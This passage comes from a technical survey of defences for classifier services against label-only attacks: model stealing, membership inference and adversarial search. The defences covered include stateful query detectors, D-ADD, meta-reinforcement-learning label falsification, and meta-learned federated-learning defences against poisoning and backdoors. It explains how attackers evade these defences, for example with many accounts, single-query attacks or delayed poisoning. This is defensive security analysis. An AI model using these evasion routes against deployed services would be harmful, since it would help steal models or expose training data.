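| Unrelated pictures | 0 / 18 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| One picture with random noise | 97 / 76 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Camera stills | 100 / 96 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

With its default settings, Blacklight caught every attack but also flagged nearly every camera. Lee and colleagues then tuned it for the best overall accuracy, which removed the false alarms but let about half of the attacks through. (They give the default version's accuracy as 26% and 28%, but these figures seem to leave out the attacks that it caught. The counts in the table imply just over 50%.)

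Tuning alone may not solve this problem. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, analysed the trade-off between detection and false alarms and derived upper limits on the detection rate for a broad class of methods that compare queries by similarity.

The new detector avoids the problem by using a second kind of evidence. It first groups similar queries much as Blacklight does, but with coarser steps and some random rounding. It then examines the classifier's confidence scores, which the operator can see even if the client gets only labels. In an attack, each query depends on earlier answers, so the score for the original label tends to drift, perhaps from 0.95 to 0.80 and then 0.65. The scores for a series of camera stills should vary without a pattern. The detector uses the Ljung–Box test,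 a standard statistical test, to check whether successive scores are related.

A real camera might produce drifting scores too, for example as a car approaches or the light fades. The detector flagged none of the camera sequences in the table, but these came from a narrow range of footage. In another test, Lee and colleagues hid attacks in a longer stream of queries that included shuffled camera stills. The shuffling would have removed any natural drift. The detector caught 98% to 100% of the attack queries, with a false-positive rate of up to 9% on ImageNet.

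That 9% is ambiguous because the paper defines the rate both as the share of benign queries that the detector flags and as the share of flagged queries that are benign. In a stream of 7,000 benign queries and 1,000 attack queries, the first definition would mean 630 false alarms and the second about 100.

The detector is also slower than Blacklight. It needs at least 15 similar queries before it can test the scores. On average, it took 20 queries to identify an attack on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet, so an attack as short as DPAttack could often finish before the detector identified it.

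### Judging the whole account

Searching for similar pictures does not help against an attacker who copies a model by sending thousands of unrelated ones. Mei and colleagues' defence, D-ADD, instead checks whether an account's pictures, taken together, differ from the training data.

It uses the classifier's own features, the numbers that a network computes from a picture before it chooses a label. Before deployment, D-ADD records the average and spread of these features for each class in the training data. It then keeps the features of the last 16 or 32 pictures from each account, groups them by predicted class, and measures how far each group is from the training pictures of that class. If there were only one feature, the distance would be

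(μ − μ₀)² + (σ − σ₀)²

where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation for the account's pictures, and μ₀ and σ₀ are those for the training pictures. Suppose the training cats have an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. An account whose "cats" have an average of 5.2 and a standard deviation of 1.1 gets a distance of 0.05. One whose "cats" have an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 2 gets a distance of 2.

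D-ADD averages these distances over the classes, giving more weight to classes with more pictures. If the average is above a threshold, the service returns a random label. A single picture from an attacker may look like an ordinary cat, but it is harder to make a whole group match the training data.

Mei and colleagues tested the defence on the label-only DFMS attack. These are the accuracies of the copies:

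| Dataset | No defence | MeCo | D-ADD | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.0% | 98.4% | 12.7% | 10% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 73.8% | 74.5% | 11.0% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.0% | 80.5% | 10.2% | 10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.7% | 65.9% | 2.9% | 1% |
| Flowers-17 | 67.1% | 60.5% | 5.6% | 5.9% |

With D-ADD, the copies were almost useless. Clean accuracy did not change on three of the datasets and fell by 0.28 percentage points on MNIST and 0.37 on CIFAR-100. The paper's text gives the largest drop as less than 0.1%, which does not match its results. No other defence in this section comes close to combining such strong protection with such a small loss of accuracy.

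The clean accuracy figures, however, are for an ideal case, because the benign users' pictures came from the same collection as the training data. The researchers also tested the CIFAR-10 classifier in a harder case, where benign users sent pictures from STL-10, a different collection with nearly the same classes, and attackers sent pictures from CIFAR-100. A threshold that let through 95% of the benign queries also let through 5.7% of the attackers'. The other 5% of benign queries would get random labels, and with ten classes, nine out of ten of those labels would be wrong. The defence would therefore give false answers to about 4.5% of benign queries.

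D-ADD also assumes that attackers have few pictures like the training data. Mei and colleagues argue that anyone with enough of them could train their own classifier. But in *Attackers Can Do Better*, attackers with CINIC-10 photographs or generated pictures still benefited from the target's labels. Oliynyk and colleagues point out that a monitor should not normally flag such pictures, because ordinary clients send similar ones. The tests of D-ADD did not include such an attacker.

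An attacker can also get around the defence by opening many accounts. D-ADD fills each new account's record with training pictures, so the first few answers are likely to be true. If an attacker can get at most 16 true answers from each account, an attack with 10,000 queries needs at least 625 accounts, and one with 10 million needs at least 625,000. The defence is therefore much stronger against data-free attacks, which use millions of queries, than against an attacker who has chosen a few thousand good pictures.

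### What the operator has to know

The defences differ most in how much they need to know about who sent each query:

| Defence | Queries it links | Response to a suspected attacker | Cost to benign users in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeCo | none | none; it adds noise to every query | 0.3 to 1.4 points of clean accuracy |
| Detector of Chen, Carlini and Wagner | recent queries from the same account | cancels the account | set to flag 0.1% of training pictures |
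| Blacklight | queries from all clients since the last reset | refuses to answer | flagged nearly all camera sequences at default settings |
| Detector of Lee and colleagues | similar queries from any client | left to the operator | flagged no benign sequences, but had a false-positive rate of up to 9% in mixed streams |
| D-ADD | last 16 or 32 queries from the same account | returns random labels | up to 0.4 points of clean accuracy, or more if clients' pictures differ from the training data |

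Attackers can evade rules applied to each account separately by opening new accounts, so these rules are only as strong as the barrier to opening one. A bank that checks its customers' identities could rely on them more than a website that asks only for an email address. Linking queries across all clients removes this weakness, but one client's queries can then cause another's to be flagged. If two people upload the same popular photograph, Blacklight may flag the second upload.

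The response also affects how much harm a false alarm does. A client who gets a refusal knows something has gone wrong and can complain, but one who gets a random label may believe it. The difference hardly matters for a photo-tagging service, but a doctor using a medical classifier would be much better off with a refusal.

Single-query membership attacks such as YOQO and OSLO give these detectors almost no evidence to use. Input noise might disrupt the attacks because they depend on placing that query precisely, but the defences in this section were not tested against either one.

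## The meta-reinforcement learning defence

Blacklight checks for near-identical pictures and D-ADD for unusual ones, and each applies one threshold to every client. A learned policy could combine several signs of an attack and decide for each query whether a false label is worth the risk. Dayong Ye, Tianqing Zhu, Kun Gao and Wanlei Zhou proposed such a policy in *Defending against Label-only Attacks via Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, published in IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security.

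According to the abstract, the policy changes the classifier's predicted labels so that attackers receive wrong labels and benign users still receive correct ones. It needs no knowledge of how the attacker behaves. The researchers report that it worked against label-only model stealing, membership inference, model inversion and adversarial examples. That would make it much broader than the fixed-rule defences, most of which target a single kind of attack.

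The article is behind a paywall, and the authors' university lists its own copy as closed access, so the policy's states, actions and rewards, the datasets and the numerical results are not openly available. Nobody appears to have published an independent test. But the general method is well documented, and some limits apply to any policy that chooses labels in this way.

### An earlier defence with random labels

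In *Label-only Model Inversion Attack*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2022) had already tried a simpler way of falsifying labels. Their classifier returned a random label with probability p, regardless of who queried it. They tested this defence against their own attack, which estimates distances to the decision boundary from μ, the share of noisy pictures that the classifier gets wrong.

Random labels inflate μ. With ten classes, a random label is wrong nine times out of ten, so the attacker measures

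μ′ = (1 − p)μ + 0.9p

With p = 0.05, a true error rate of 1% appears to the attacker as 5.45%, which shrinks the estimated distance from 2.33σ to 1.60σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the attacker's noise. At a true error rate of 16%, the distance shrinks only from 0.99σ to 0.85σ. The defence therefore distorts the estimate most where the classifier is most confident. But an attacker who knows p can, with enough queries, remove the distortion by solving the equation for μ.

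At p = 0.05, the reconstructed digits 2, 5, 6 and 8 were hard to identify. On FaceScrub, a set of face photographs, one man's reconstructed face was missing his beard. Ye and colleagues concluded that the defence was effective in some situations but not in others, and left a thorough study for later.

They also kept p below the classifier's error rate, since it makes some mistakes anyway. Even so, a ten-class classifier with 95% accuracy would drop to about 90.8% at p = 0.05, which nearly doubles the number of mistakes. A policy that falsified labels only for attackers would avoid most of this loss of accuracy.

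### Reward after adaptation

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for policy parameters θ, usually the weights of a neural network, that maximize the expected total reward:

J(θ) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. Training on a mixture of tasks gives a compromise that does reasonably well on average.

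Meta-reinforcement learning maximizes the reward that the policy earns once it has adapted to a task:

maximize E[J_T(U_T(θ))] over tasks T drawn from p(T)

The distribution p(T) describes how often each task occurs. U_T(θ) denotes the parameters after the policy has adapted to task T with a small amount of experience, and J_T is the expected reward in that task.

This can lead to a very different starting point. For example, a policy might have a single parameter θ and face two equally common tasks. In task A, the penalty is 4θ², so the best value of θ is 0. In task B, the penalty is (θ − 10)², so the best value is 10. To adapt, the policy takes one step downhill, equal to 0.1 times the slope of the penalty. This removes 80% of the distance to the best value in task A, but only 20% in task B, where the slope is gentler.

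| Training method | Best starting value | Average penalty before adapting | Average penalty after adapting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on both tasks | 2 | 40 | 20.8 |
| Meta-learning | 8 | 130 | 6.4 |

Meta-learning starts close to the best value for task B because the policy can recover quickly in task A. This starting point performs much worse before adaptation and much better afterwards. This could be a problem for a defended classifier because a client's first queries arrive before the policy has had time to adapt. If training counts only the later rewards, it doesn't reward the policy for handling those first queries well.

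### Adapting by gradient steps

Chelsea Finn, Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine introduced the best-known gradient-based method, MAML ("model-agnostic meta-learning"), in 2017. *MACML*, a paper on detecting intrusions into networks of connected devices, classes MAML as an optimization-based method: it learns a set of initial parameters from which a few gradient steps are enough for a new task. For reinforcement learning, each round works as follows:

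1. Draw several tasks and run the current policy in each one.
2. For each task, use the rewards to estimate which small change to θ would help most, and take a step in that direction: θ_T = θ + α∇J_T(θ).
3. Run each adjusted policy in its own task and record the new rewards.
4. Change the original θ in the direction that would most improve those new rewards.

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, and α sets the step size. The fourth step takes a lot of computation because it requires calculating how a change to the starting point would alter the result of the second step. A version that ignores this effect takes less, and MetaDFME's update rule is simpler still.

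### Adapting by memory

RL², which Yan Duan and colleagues described in 2016, adapts without changing any weights. Its policy is a recurrent network, meaning one that carries a list of numbers, called its hidden state, from each step to the next. The hidden state acts as a memory:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, oₜ, aₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁)

Here hₜ is the memory at step t, oₜ is the latest observation, and aₜ₋₁ and rₜ₋₁ are the previous action and reward. The network uses hₜ to choose its next action. During training, it keeps its memory within a task and clears it when the task changes. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the weights slowly over many tasks, until the network learns to use its memory to identify the current task.

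The RL² training objective counts all the rewards the policy earns in a task, including those it earns while still identifying the task. This suits a labelling defence better than an objective that ignores the early queries.

Storing a memory for each client also takes less space than storing a copy of the weights. If a policy with a million weights adapts all of them to each client, each copy takes about 4 megabytes, and a million clients need about 4 terabytes. A memory of 256 numbers takes about a kilobyte, so a million clients need about a gigabyte.

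### The labelling decision as an example

A small version of the labelling decision illustrates how these parts could fit together, though Ye, Zhu, Gao and Zhou used a different design.

| Part of the problem | In the illustration |
|---|---|
| Task | The kind of client, which the policy cannot see: an ordinary user, a security camera, an attacker searching for the boundary, a model thief and so on |
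| Observation | The client's recent queries, with the classifier's true labels and scores |
| Action | Return the true label or a false one |
| Reward | +1 for a false label to an attacker, −10 for a false label to a benign user, 0 for a true label |

If q is the probability that the client is hostile, a false label raises the expected reward only when q is greater than 10 × (1 − q). The policy should therefore return a false label only when q is above about 91%. If the penalty for giving a benign user a false label were 100 points instead of 10, the threshold would be about 99%.

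Suppose that 1% of clients are attackers and the rest are ordinary users. After the first query, an attacker sends a near-copy of an earlier picture 80% of the time, compared with 2% for an ordinary user. Each near-copy multiplies the odds that the client is an attacker by 40. The next table shows the probability that a client is an attacker if every query since the first has been a near-copy. In the last column, 4% of clients are security cameras, which send near-copies 95% of the time.

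| Near-copies so far | Probability of an attacker, no cameras | Probability of an attacker, with cameras |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 29% | 12% |
| 2 | 94% | 15% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 4% |

Two near-copies are enough to justify a false label if none of the clients are cameras. If some are, near-copies alone are never enough, and a long run of them makes the client look more like a camera. The policy would then need other evidence, such as the drifting scores that Lee and colleagues used. If the developers forgot to include cameras in training, the policy would learn the middle column and start giving false labels to about 90% of cameras by their third picture. The choice of benign clients for training therefore matters as much as the choice of attacks.

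### When a false label does the most damage

So far, the example could be a simple detector with a threshold. Reinforcement learning becomes useful when the effect of a false label depends on its timing. One false label can spoil a halving search, but the damage depends on which query gets it. In a ten-query search, the errors are:

| Query with the false answer | Average error in the attacker's result |
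|---|---|
| 1st | 25% of the line |
| 3rd | 6% |
| 5th | 1.6% |
| 10th | 0.05% |

A false answer to the first query of a search does about 500 times as much damage as one to the tenth, but at the first query the defender has almost no evidence that the client is hostile. A policy that waits for conclusive evidence may act too late to protect much in that search. Attacks such as HopSkipJump run many searches in a row, though, which gives the policy further chances.

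A reward of +1 for every false label ignores this difference. A better reward would depend on how badly the attack fails. For an adversarial search, this could be the size of the change that the attacker still needs at the end. For model stealing, it could be how often the finished copy disagrees with the original, but then the developers would have to train a copy at the end of every simulated attack. For model inversion, they would have to generate pictures and check them with another classifier. To train one policy against all four kinds of attack, they would also have to decide how to compare these measures, because there is no natural way to weigh a 5% drop in a copy's agreement with the original against a 5% drop in recognized faces.

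Earlier answers also restrict later ones. The policy has to store its false answers and repeat them, or a client who sends the same picture twice will notice the change. Attackers using the halving search can check the boundary they find by querying a point on each side of it, so a convincing false boundary may take several consistent false labels.

A content filter that returns "safe" for a forbidden picture lets the picture through, even if the false answer was meant to confuse an attacker. Likewise, a phone that accepts a stranger's face as its owner's lets the stranger in. Such services could safely mislead attackers only by returning "forbidden" when the classifier's actual answer is "safe", or "not the owner" when it is "owner". A policy for these services therefore needs a heavy penalty for letting the wrong input through, whoever sent it.

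### The missing reward

Nobody can calculate the reward in the illustration once the service is running. The operator knows which queries arrived and which labels the service returned, but not which clients were hostile. A benign user may never notice a false label, and an attacker has no reason to report a failed search.

The developers therefore have to train the policy on simulated clients whose roles they know. They can run attack programs against their own classifier and replay ordinary traffic to represent benign users. A later defence by Kun Gao, one of the four researchers, has the same requirement. *Towards Robust and Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (Gao, 2025) used ordinary reinforcement learning with an "attack oracle", a component that calculates during training how well an attack does on each sample.

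The missing reward also affects adaptation after deployment, because MAML's gradient step uses rewards from the new task and there are none for a new client. Security teams sometimes have labelled examples they can use instead. *A systematic review of DoS and DDoS attack detection in cloud environments*, which covers attacks that overwhelm a server with traffic, describes meta-learning as adapting to new tasks from a few such examples. A classifier's operator could ask analysts to label some clients as hostile or benign, but an attack of 20 queries would be over before the analysts had looked at it.

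A memory-based policy can avoid the problem if the developers modify RL² by removing the previous reward from the network's inputs. The network then learns to recognize the kind of client from the queries alone. The developers still use the simulated reward to train the weights, but the finished policy doesn't need it.

User complaints are an unreliable source of reward. Benign users may report false labels they notice, but attackers can complain too, and so teach the policy to answer them truthfully. *Sampling Attacks on Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2022) demonstrates a related danger. In its experiments, an attacker multiplied the reward signals by a chosen factor during training, which distorted the learner's estimate of its progress. The policy's actual performance got steadily worse in some tasks and stayed modest in others.

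The need for simulated attackers also limits what "without knowledge of the attacker's behaviour" can mean. It could mean that the policy is not told which attack a client is using, which a memory-based policy can manage. It could also mean that the defence works against attacks its developers never considered. This is a much stronger claim, because meta-learning optimizes for tasks drawn from p(T) and provides no guarantee for other tasks. Researchers could test this claim by leaving a whole kind of attack, such as model inversion, out of training and then measuring how well the policy defends against it.

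Attackers who learn are especially hard to simulate, because a fixed attack program does not respond to the policy. In federated learning, where many parties train one model together, *Meta Stackelberg Game* (2024) describes existing defences as inadequate against attackers who use reinforcement learning to pursue long-term goals.

### Who receives the false labels

Even an accurate policy can send most of its false labels to benign users if attacks are rare. Take a service that receives a million queries a day, of which 1% are hostile. The policy falsifies 90% of the answers to hostile queries and 1% of the answers to benign ones:

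- 10,000 hostile queries × 90% = 9,000 false labels
- 990,000 benign queries × 1% = 9,900 false labels

Benign users receive 9,900 of the 18,900 false labels, or 52%. Clean accuracy falls by only about one percentage point, so a test that reported clean accuracy alone would make this policy look harmless. The result depends heavily on how common attacks are:

| Hostile share of queries | False labels to attackers | False labels to benign users | Share going to benign users |
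|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90,000 | 9,000 | 9% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 52% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 9,990 | 92% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 9,999 | 99% |

To keep benign users' share of the false labels to a tenth or less, the policy could falsify only about one benign answer in 1,000 if 1% of queries were hostile, and about one in 10,000 if 0.1% were.

The simulator can make this worse if it contains too many attackers. If half of the simulated clients in the example without cameras are hostile, a single near-copy raises the probability that the client is an attacker to 98%, and the policy learns to falsify labels from that point on. But if only 1% of real clients are hostile, a client who has sent one near-copy has a 71% chance of being benign. Developers can correct for this if they know how common attacks are on the real service, but few operators can measure that.

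Among benign users, the false labels would go mostly to those whose queries resemble an attack, such as a camera owner or a researcher testing how the classifier handles noisy pictures. A 1% average could mean that one client in a hundred gets almost nothing but false labels and finds the service useless. The average clean accuracy would be the same as if every client got one false label per hundred queries.

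### Attacks that leave little history

Oksuz and colleagues point out that rate limits and query detection hamper membership attacks that send thousands of queries per record. A policy also has plenty of time to adapt to such attacks, but not to YOQO and OSLO, which send one query per record.

OSLO also finds more members than the older attacks. Peng and colleagues report that, on CIFAR-100, it finds at least 7 times as many at a false-positive rate of 1%, and at least 22 times as many at 0.1%.

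A simple inequality limits every policy, however its developers trained it:

P(false label | attacker) − P(false label | benign user) ≤ D

D is the total variation distance between the query histories of the two kinds of client. It measures how well anyone could tell the clients apart by their queries. It is 0 if their histories look alike and 1 if they never overlap. The policy in the base-rate example falsifies 90% of hostile answers and 1% of benign ones, which is possible only if D is at least 0.89.

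In the gap attack, the attacker sends an unaltered record once. If a benign user might send the same record, D is zero and the policy cannot favour the user over the attacker. The operator could look the record up in the training data and falsify some of the answers about members. If the classifier is right about every training record and 60% of new ones, falsifying 40% of the answers about members would remove the difference the gap attack relies on. But a hospital that asked about a patient in the training data would then get a false answer 40% of the time.

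YOQO and OSLO send altered pictures, which a policy may be able to detect. The operator can also see the classifier's scores and internal features for each picture. But if 1% of clients are hostile and the policy requires a 91% probability that a client is hostile, the evidence from a single picture has to be about 990 times as common among attackers as among benign users. Evidence that is 40 times as common among attackers raises the probability only to 29%.

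If the policy can't recognize the picture, it can only falsify answers at random. If the service replaced 1% of the labels, each with one of the other 99 chosen at random, the share of CIFAR-100 members that OSLO finds would fall only from 18.9% to 18.7%. Replacing half of the labels would reduce that share to 9.9%, with the false-positive rate still at 1%, but no service could accept so many mistakes.

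An attack that needs only one query per record can still send many queries from one account. An attacker who tests 1,000 people from the same account leaves a history of 1,000 altered pictures, and a policy with a memory might learn to spot what they have in common. The attacker can avoid this by spreading the queries over many accounts. An attacker interested in just one person needs only one account and leaves a history of one picture.

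Short adversarial attacks pose a milder version of the same problem. The policy would have to recognize an attack as short as DPAttack within the first few queries to have much effect on it.

A long query history doesn't always help either. When a model thief sends ordinary photographs, each query adds little evidence of an attack but gives the thief another true label. The policy could treat heavy use as suspicious, but the service's best customers also send many queries.

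## Meta-learned defences in other security problems

Ye, Zhu, Gao and Zhou's numerical results are not openly available, so the best public evidence on meta-learned defences comes from other security problems. Federated learning provides the most detailed tests of whether a meta-learned policy works against an attacker it never trained on.

### Poisoned updates

In federated learning, a server sends the current model to many clients, such as phones or hospitals. Each client trains the model on its own data and returns only the changes to the weights, known as an update. The server averages the updates, applies the result to the model and starts another round. Because the server has no access to the data, a malicious client can return any update. Poisoning attacks aim to ruin the model's overall accuracy. Backdoor attacks do not change how the model labels ordinary pictures, but make it give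 a chosen label to any picture containing a "trigger", such as a small pattern in one corner.

Servers already have several defences. They can shorten any update above a certain length, and they can drop the most extreme values for each weight before averaging. If five clients propose changes of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 9, the ordinary average is 1.96, but without the highest and lowest values it is 0.23. NeuroClip limits the outputs of individual neurons in the trained model, which can suppress a backdoor.

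The settings for these defences are hard to choose. In one CIFAR-10 test, tightening the length limit from 0.2 to 0.05 cut a backdoor's success rate from 99.9% to 43.9%, but the model's accuracy also fell from 63.1% to 36.1%. *A First Order Meta Stackelberg Method for Robust Federated Learning* (2023) proposes a learned policy that can adjust the defence during training. In the experiments, the policy takes the weights of the model's last two hidden layers as input and sets the length limit, the share of extreme values to drop, and the strength of the NeuroClip step. The figures for this method come from its developers' own 2023 and 2024 manuscripts and are best treated as preliminary.

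### Training against attackers that respond

In a Stackelberg game, one player (the leader) commits to a strategy first, and the other (the follower) chooses the best response to it. Here the server leads and the attacker follows. The server looks for the starting policy θ that solves

maximize E[J_D(θ + η∇J_D(θ), φ*)] over attack types

where J_D is the defender's expected reward, η is the size of the adaptation step, and φ* is the attacker's best response to the adapted policy. Without φ*, this is the ordinary meta-reinforcement learning objective.

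A simple example shows why the attacker's response to the defence matters. Suppose a server rejects updates above some length, honest updates are never longer than 3, and the attack program used in training always sends updates of length 10. Any limit between 3 and 10 works perfectly in training, so training does not favour 3 over 9. But an attacker who learns the limit will send updates just below it, and these can be three times as long if the limit is 9 instead of 3. A policy trained against that attacker would learn to keep the limit close to 3.

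Each round of training has four steps:

1. Draw ten attackers from the training set.
2. Let the defence policy adapt to each one.
3. Let each attacker train against the adapted policy.
4. Move the original policy in the direction that works better against the improved attackers.

The plain version of meta-reinforcement learning leaves out the third step because its attackers are fixed programs. Both versions train in a simulation with 10 clients, using images generated from a small sample of real data. The policy then continues to adapt during the real training with 100 clients, for 50 rounds on MNIST and 100 rounds on CIFAR-10.

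The researchers proved that the game-based training approaches a point where no small change would help either player by more than a tolerance ε. The number of training rounds grows in proportion to 1/ε² and the number of simulated runs per round to 1/ε⁴, so halving ε takes about 64 times as many simulated runs in total. This result is local, so a much better policy could exist elsewhere. The proof assumes that the defender loses whatever the attacker gains.

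A second theorem limits how much worse a policy can do against an unseen attacker. The limit depends on the total variation distance between the records of play that the old and new attackers would produce. Over a long game, this distance can be large even for similar attackers. If one attacker sends a large update in 50% of rounds and another in 60%, the distance is only 0.1 after one round but about 0.85 after 200. The limit on the defender's loss would then be at least 85% of the maximum total reward, so the theorem guarantees very little unless the new attacker is almost the same as an old one.

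### Known attacks and new combinations

The researchers first tested the plain version on CIFAR-10 against attacks it had seen in training. The table gives the model's accuracy followed by the backdoor's success rate. "Reversed updates" push the model away from the direction honest clients move it, and a "split backdoor" divides the trigger among several malicious clients. FLTrust, a fixed-rule defence, evaluates updates using a small set of trusted data. The researchers combined it with NeuroClip and tuned the clipping range by hand.

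| Attack | Simple averaging | FLTrust with NeuroClip | Plain meta-reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% / 10.0% | 71.0% / 10.6% | 70.5% / 10.0% |
| Reversed updates | 13.7% / 3.1% | 66.6% / 9.7% | 68.6% / 6.4% |
| Backdoor | 71.4% / 100% | 71.0% / 10.6% | 71.1% / 1.4% |
| Split backdoor | 70.1% / 78.2% | 66.2% / 99.5% | 67.0% / 28.4% |
| Reversed updates and backdoor | 31.0% / 82.2% | 68.2% / 2.7% | 69.5% / 0.3% |
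| Local poisoning and split backdoor | 11.2% / 18.2% | 60.3% / 84.2% | 69.3% / 21.4% |

The last two rows are the most interesting, because the policy had trained on each attack separately but never on the combinations. It handled both well. (FLTrust's results with no attack and with the ordinary backdoor are identical to four decimal places, which is probably a copying error.)

Adaptation during the real training was essential. Under the reversed-updates attack, a policy that had trained in the simulation but could not adapt afterwards left the CIFAR-10 model with 12.8% accuracy, close to guessing. A policy that adapted from a random starting point reached 37.6%. On MNIST, accuracy was 61.3% with the first policy and 41.3% with the second, compared with 89.5% for the game-based version with both stages. The simulation evidently differs too much from real training for a policy to rely on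 it alone.

### Attackers outside the training set

The clearest comparison between the two versions used a poisoning attacker trained by reinforcement learning. The plain version, which had trained only on fixed attacks, adapted slowly to this attacker on MNIST and failed to adapt on CIFAR-10. The game-based version, which had trained against learning attackers, adapted quickly on both datasets and reached about 90% accuracy on MNIST and 70% on CIFAR-10.

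In the reverse test, the game-based version faced local model poisoning, a fixed attack it had never trained on. By the end of training in the 2023 experiments, it was less than five percentage points behind the plain version, which had trained on that attack. Training against learning attackers therefore seems to carry over to fixed attacks better than the other way around.

The learning attackers in these comparisons came from the same family as those used to train the game-based version, which gave it a large advantage over the plain one. The researchers later tested the game-based version against two adaptive attacks that were new to it. Its accuracy on MNIST was 86.9% and 87.2% against these, compared with 86.5% against the familiar attacker. But one of the new attackers was a restricted form of the familiar one, able to adjust one number instead of three, and would not normally be more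 dangerous.

The attackers also trained only against the defender's starting policy, before the real training began, and did not keep learning as the defender adapted. In the mathematical game, the attacker responds to the adapted policy, so these tests gave the defender an advantage it lacks there.

If the policy adapts for only the first 100 rounds, an attacker could also behave honestly until round 101, giving the policy nothing to adapt to. *StratFL* (Twarakavi and Nadendla, 2026) studies attackers who poison only some of the rounds. In its defence, which is not meta-learned, the server and the attacker each keep updating their beliefs about the other because neither can see the other's actions. The paper reports a 10% improvement in accuracy over earlier defences on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

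Other work suggests that much of the benefit may come from the choice of opponents used in training. *PoolFlip* (2025) trained defenders for a game in which two players compete for control of shared resources. Against unseen opponents, a defender trained by a game-based method earned an average reward of 32, compared with 14 for one trained by iterated best response, where each player repeatedly trains against the other's latest strategy. In *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (2026), attackers in a simulated company network learned to use new kinds of action. After training against them, the defender improved against the new attackers and remained robust to the old ones. None of these defenders was meta-learned, so a fair test of meta-learning would compare it with ordinary training on equally varied, responsive opponents.

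### Backdoors the defender cannot identify

The game-based version was less reliable against backdoors when the server lacked key facts. On MNIST, it cut the success rate of an ordinary backdoor to 0.9% and that of a learned one to 21.0%, while CRFL, a fixed-rule defence, left them at 42.5% and 89.9%. CRFL did slightly better against the split backdoor, at 21.5% compared with 22.6%.

In one CIFAR-10 test, the server had the trigger but not the attacker's target label. The policy had trained on all ten possible labels, but its protection was unstable because it sometimes defended against the wrong one. In another test, the server had the target label but not the trigger, and the backdoor still worked nearly 50% of the time at the end of training.

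Protection improved when the server inferred the missing facts during training. It reconstructed approximations of clients' images from their updates and searched the model for trigger patterns. The researchers blurred the reconstructed images to protect privacy, but reconstructing them at all is in tension with the purpose of federated learning, which is to keep clients' data away from the server.

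Even in the simpler poisoning tests, results depended on a small sample of real data. The game-based version reached 89.5% accuracy under the reversed-updates attack with 100 trusted MNIST pictures, but only 69.0% with 20 pictures, which happened to omit two of the ten classes.

### A learned threshold for network access

In a smaller study, *Scenario-Agnostic Zero-Trust Defense with Explainable Threshold Policy*, Ge, Li and Zhu (2023) applied meta-learning to stolen accounts. The administrator in their model cannot see whether an attacker controls an account, only whether a monitoring system raises an alert. The administrator keeps a trust score, the probability that a legitimate user controls the account, and resets the account when the score falls below a threshold.

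The monitor in their experiments raises an alert 90% of the time for a stolen account and 10% of the time for a legitimate one. If the trust score starts at 90%, one alert lowers it to

(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 50%

and a second lowers it to 10%, ignoring the chance that the account changes hands in between. The best threshold depends on how vulnerable the system is and how well attackers can hide. Meta-learning chooses a starting threshold that one gradient step can adjust to new conditions. An administrator can also understand a single threshold much more easily than a neural network.

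Across ten sets of simulated conditions, the adapted threshold reduced the cost modestly, by between 0.2% and 6.5% compared with a fixed threshold chosen for average conditions. With a distribution based on real attack groups catalogued by MITRE, the average cost fell from 28.89 to 27.89. Ge and colleagues also trained a version to minimize the worst-case cost. Its cost under the MITRE distribution was 32.11, about 15% higher than that of the ordinary meta-learned version, but its cost under the worst-case distribution was 4% lower (32.48 compared with 33.75).

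In the main comparisons, the test conditions came from the same distributions as the training conditions, so the results show adaptation to new examples of familiar attackers. The gradient step also requires simulating the new conditions, which the administrator can do only after estimating how the new attacker behaves.

### Corrupting the training rewards

Meta-reinforcement learning can itself be attacked. In *Sampling Attacks on Meta Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Lei and Zhu studied an attacker who has broken into the training system and can intercept rewards sent from the simulator to the learner. The attacker sees the current policy and its recorded runs, and multiplies the rewards by δ.

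An attacker who changes only the rewards used for adaptation changes the size of the adaptation step, so training finds a starting point suited to the wrong step size. In the earlier two-task example with one parameter, the best starting value was 8, and the average penalty after adaptation was 6.4. If an attacker halves the slopes used for adaptation during training, the policy learns to start at 3.6. When it is then deployed with unaltered feedback, its average penalty is 14.1, more than twice as high.

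Li, Lei and Zhu tested two versions of the attack. The intermittent version changes δ only when the learner's policy has settled, while the persistent version changes it at every update. The tasks were moving a point to a goal and making a simulated cheetah run at a set speed. Rewards closer to zero are better:

| Task | No attack | Intermittent attack | Persistent attack | Persistent attack with robust training |
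|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal | −10.9 | −30.1 | −298.8 | −11.5 |
| Running at a set speed | −63.4 | −129.3 | −101.1 | −63.3 |

The paper describes this as serious damage from a minor effort. That fits the cheetah example, where a δ of 0.967 was enough to stop the cheetah from learning to run forward. In the navigation example, however, δ was −12.96, which reverses every reward and makes it 13 times as large. A simple check on the range of the rewards might detect that.

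In robust training, the learner takes smaller steps than the attacker so that the policy trains against the worst δ. This almost eliminated the damage in these tests. But the experiment also made the attacker's steps ten times larger than in the ordinary attack, and a real defender can't control the attacker's step size.

### What carries over to label-only attacks

The training method should also work for label services, where the operator again commits to a policy before attackers probe it. Developers could therefore train the policy against simulated attackers that learn to avoid its false labels, and could let it adjust existing defences, such as the amount of input noise or the threshold for matching similar queries. The federated results suggest that a policy trained only against fixed attacks such as HopSkipJump and RayS might defend poorly against an attacker who adapts.

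The step that made the federated defence work is much harder to copy:

| | Federated learning server | Label service |
|---|---|---|
| What it sees | Clients' updates and the shared model | Queries and the classifier's own outputs |
| How it can judge its defence | Test the model's accuracy on sample data | No direct measure of whether it misled an attacker or a benign user |
| Time to adapt | 50 to 100 rounds in the experiments | Sometimes a single query |
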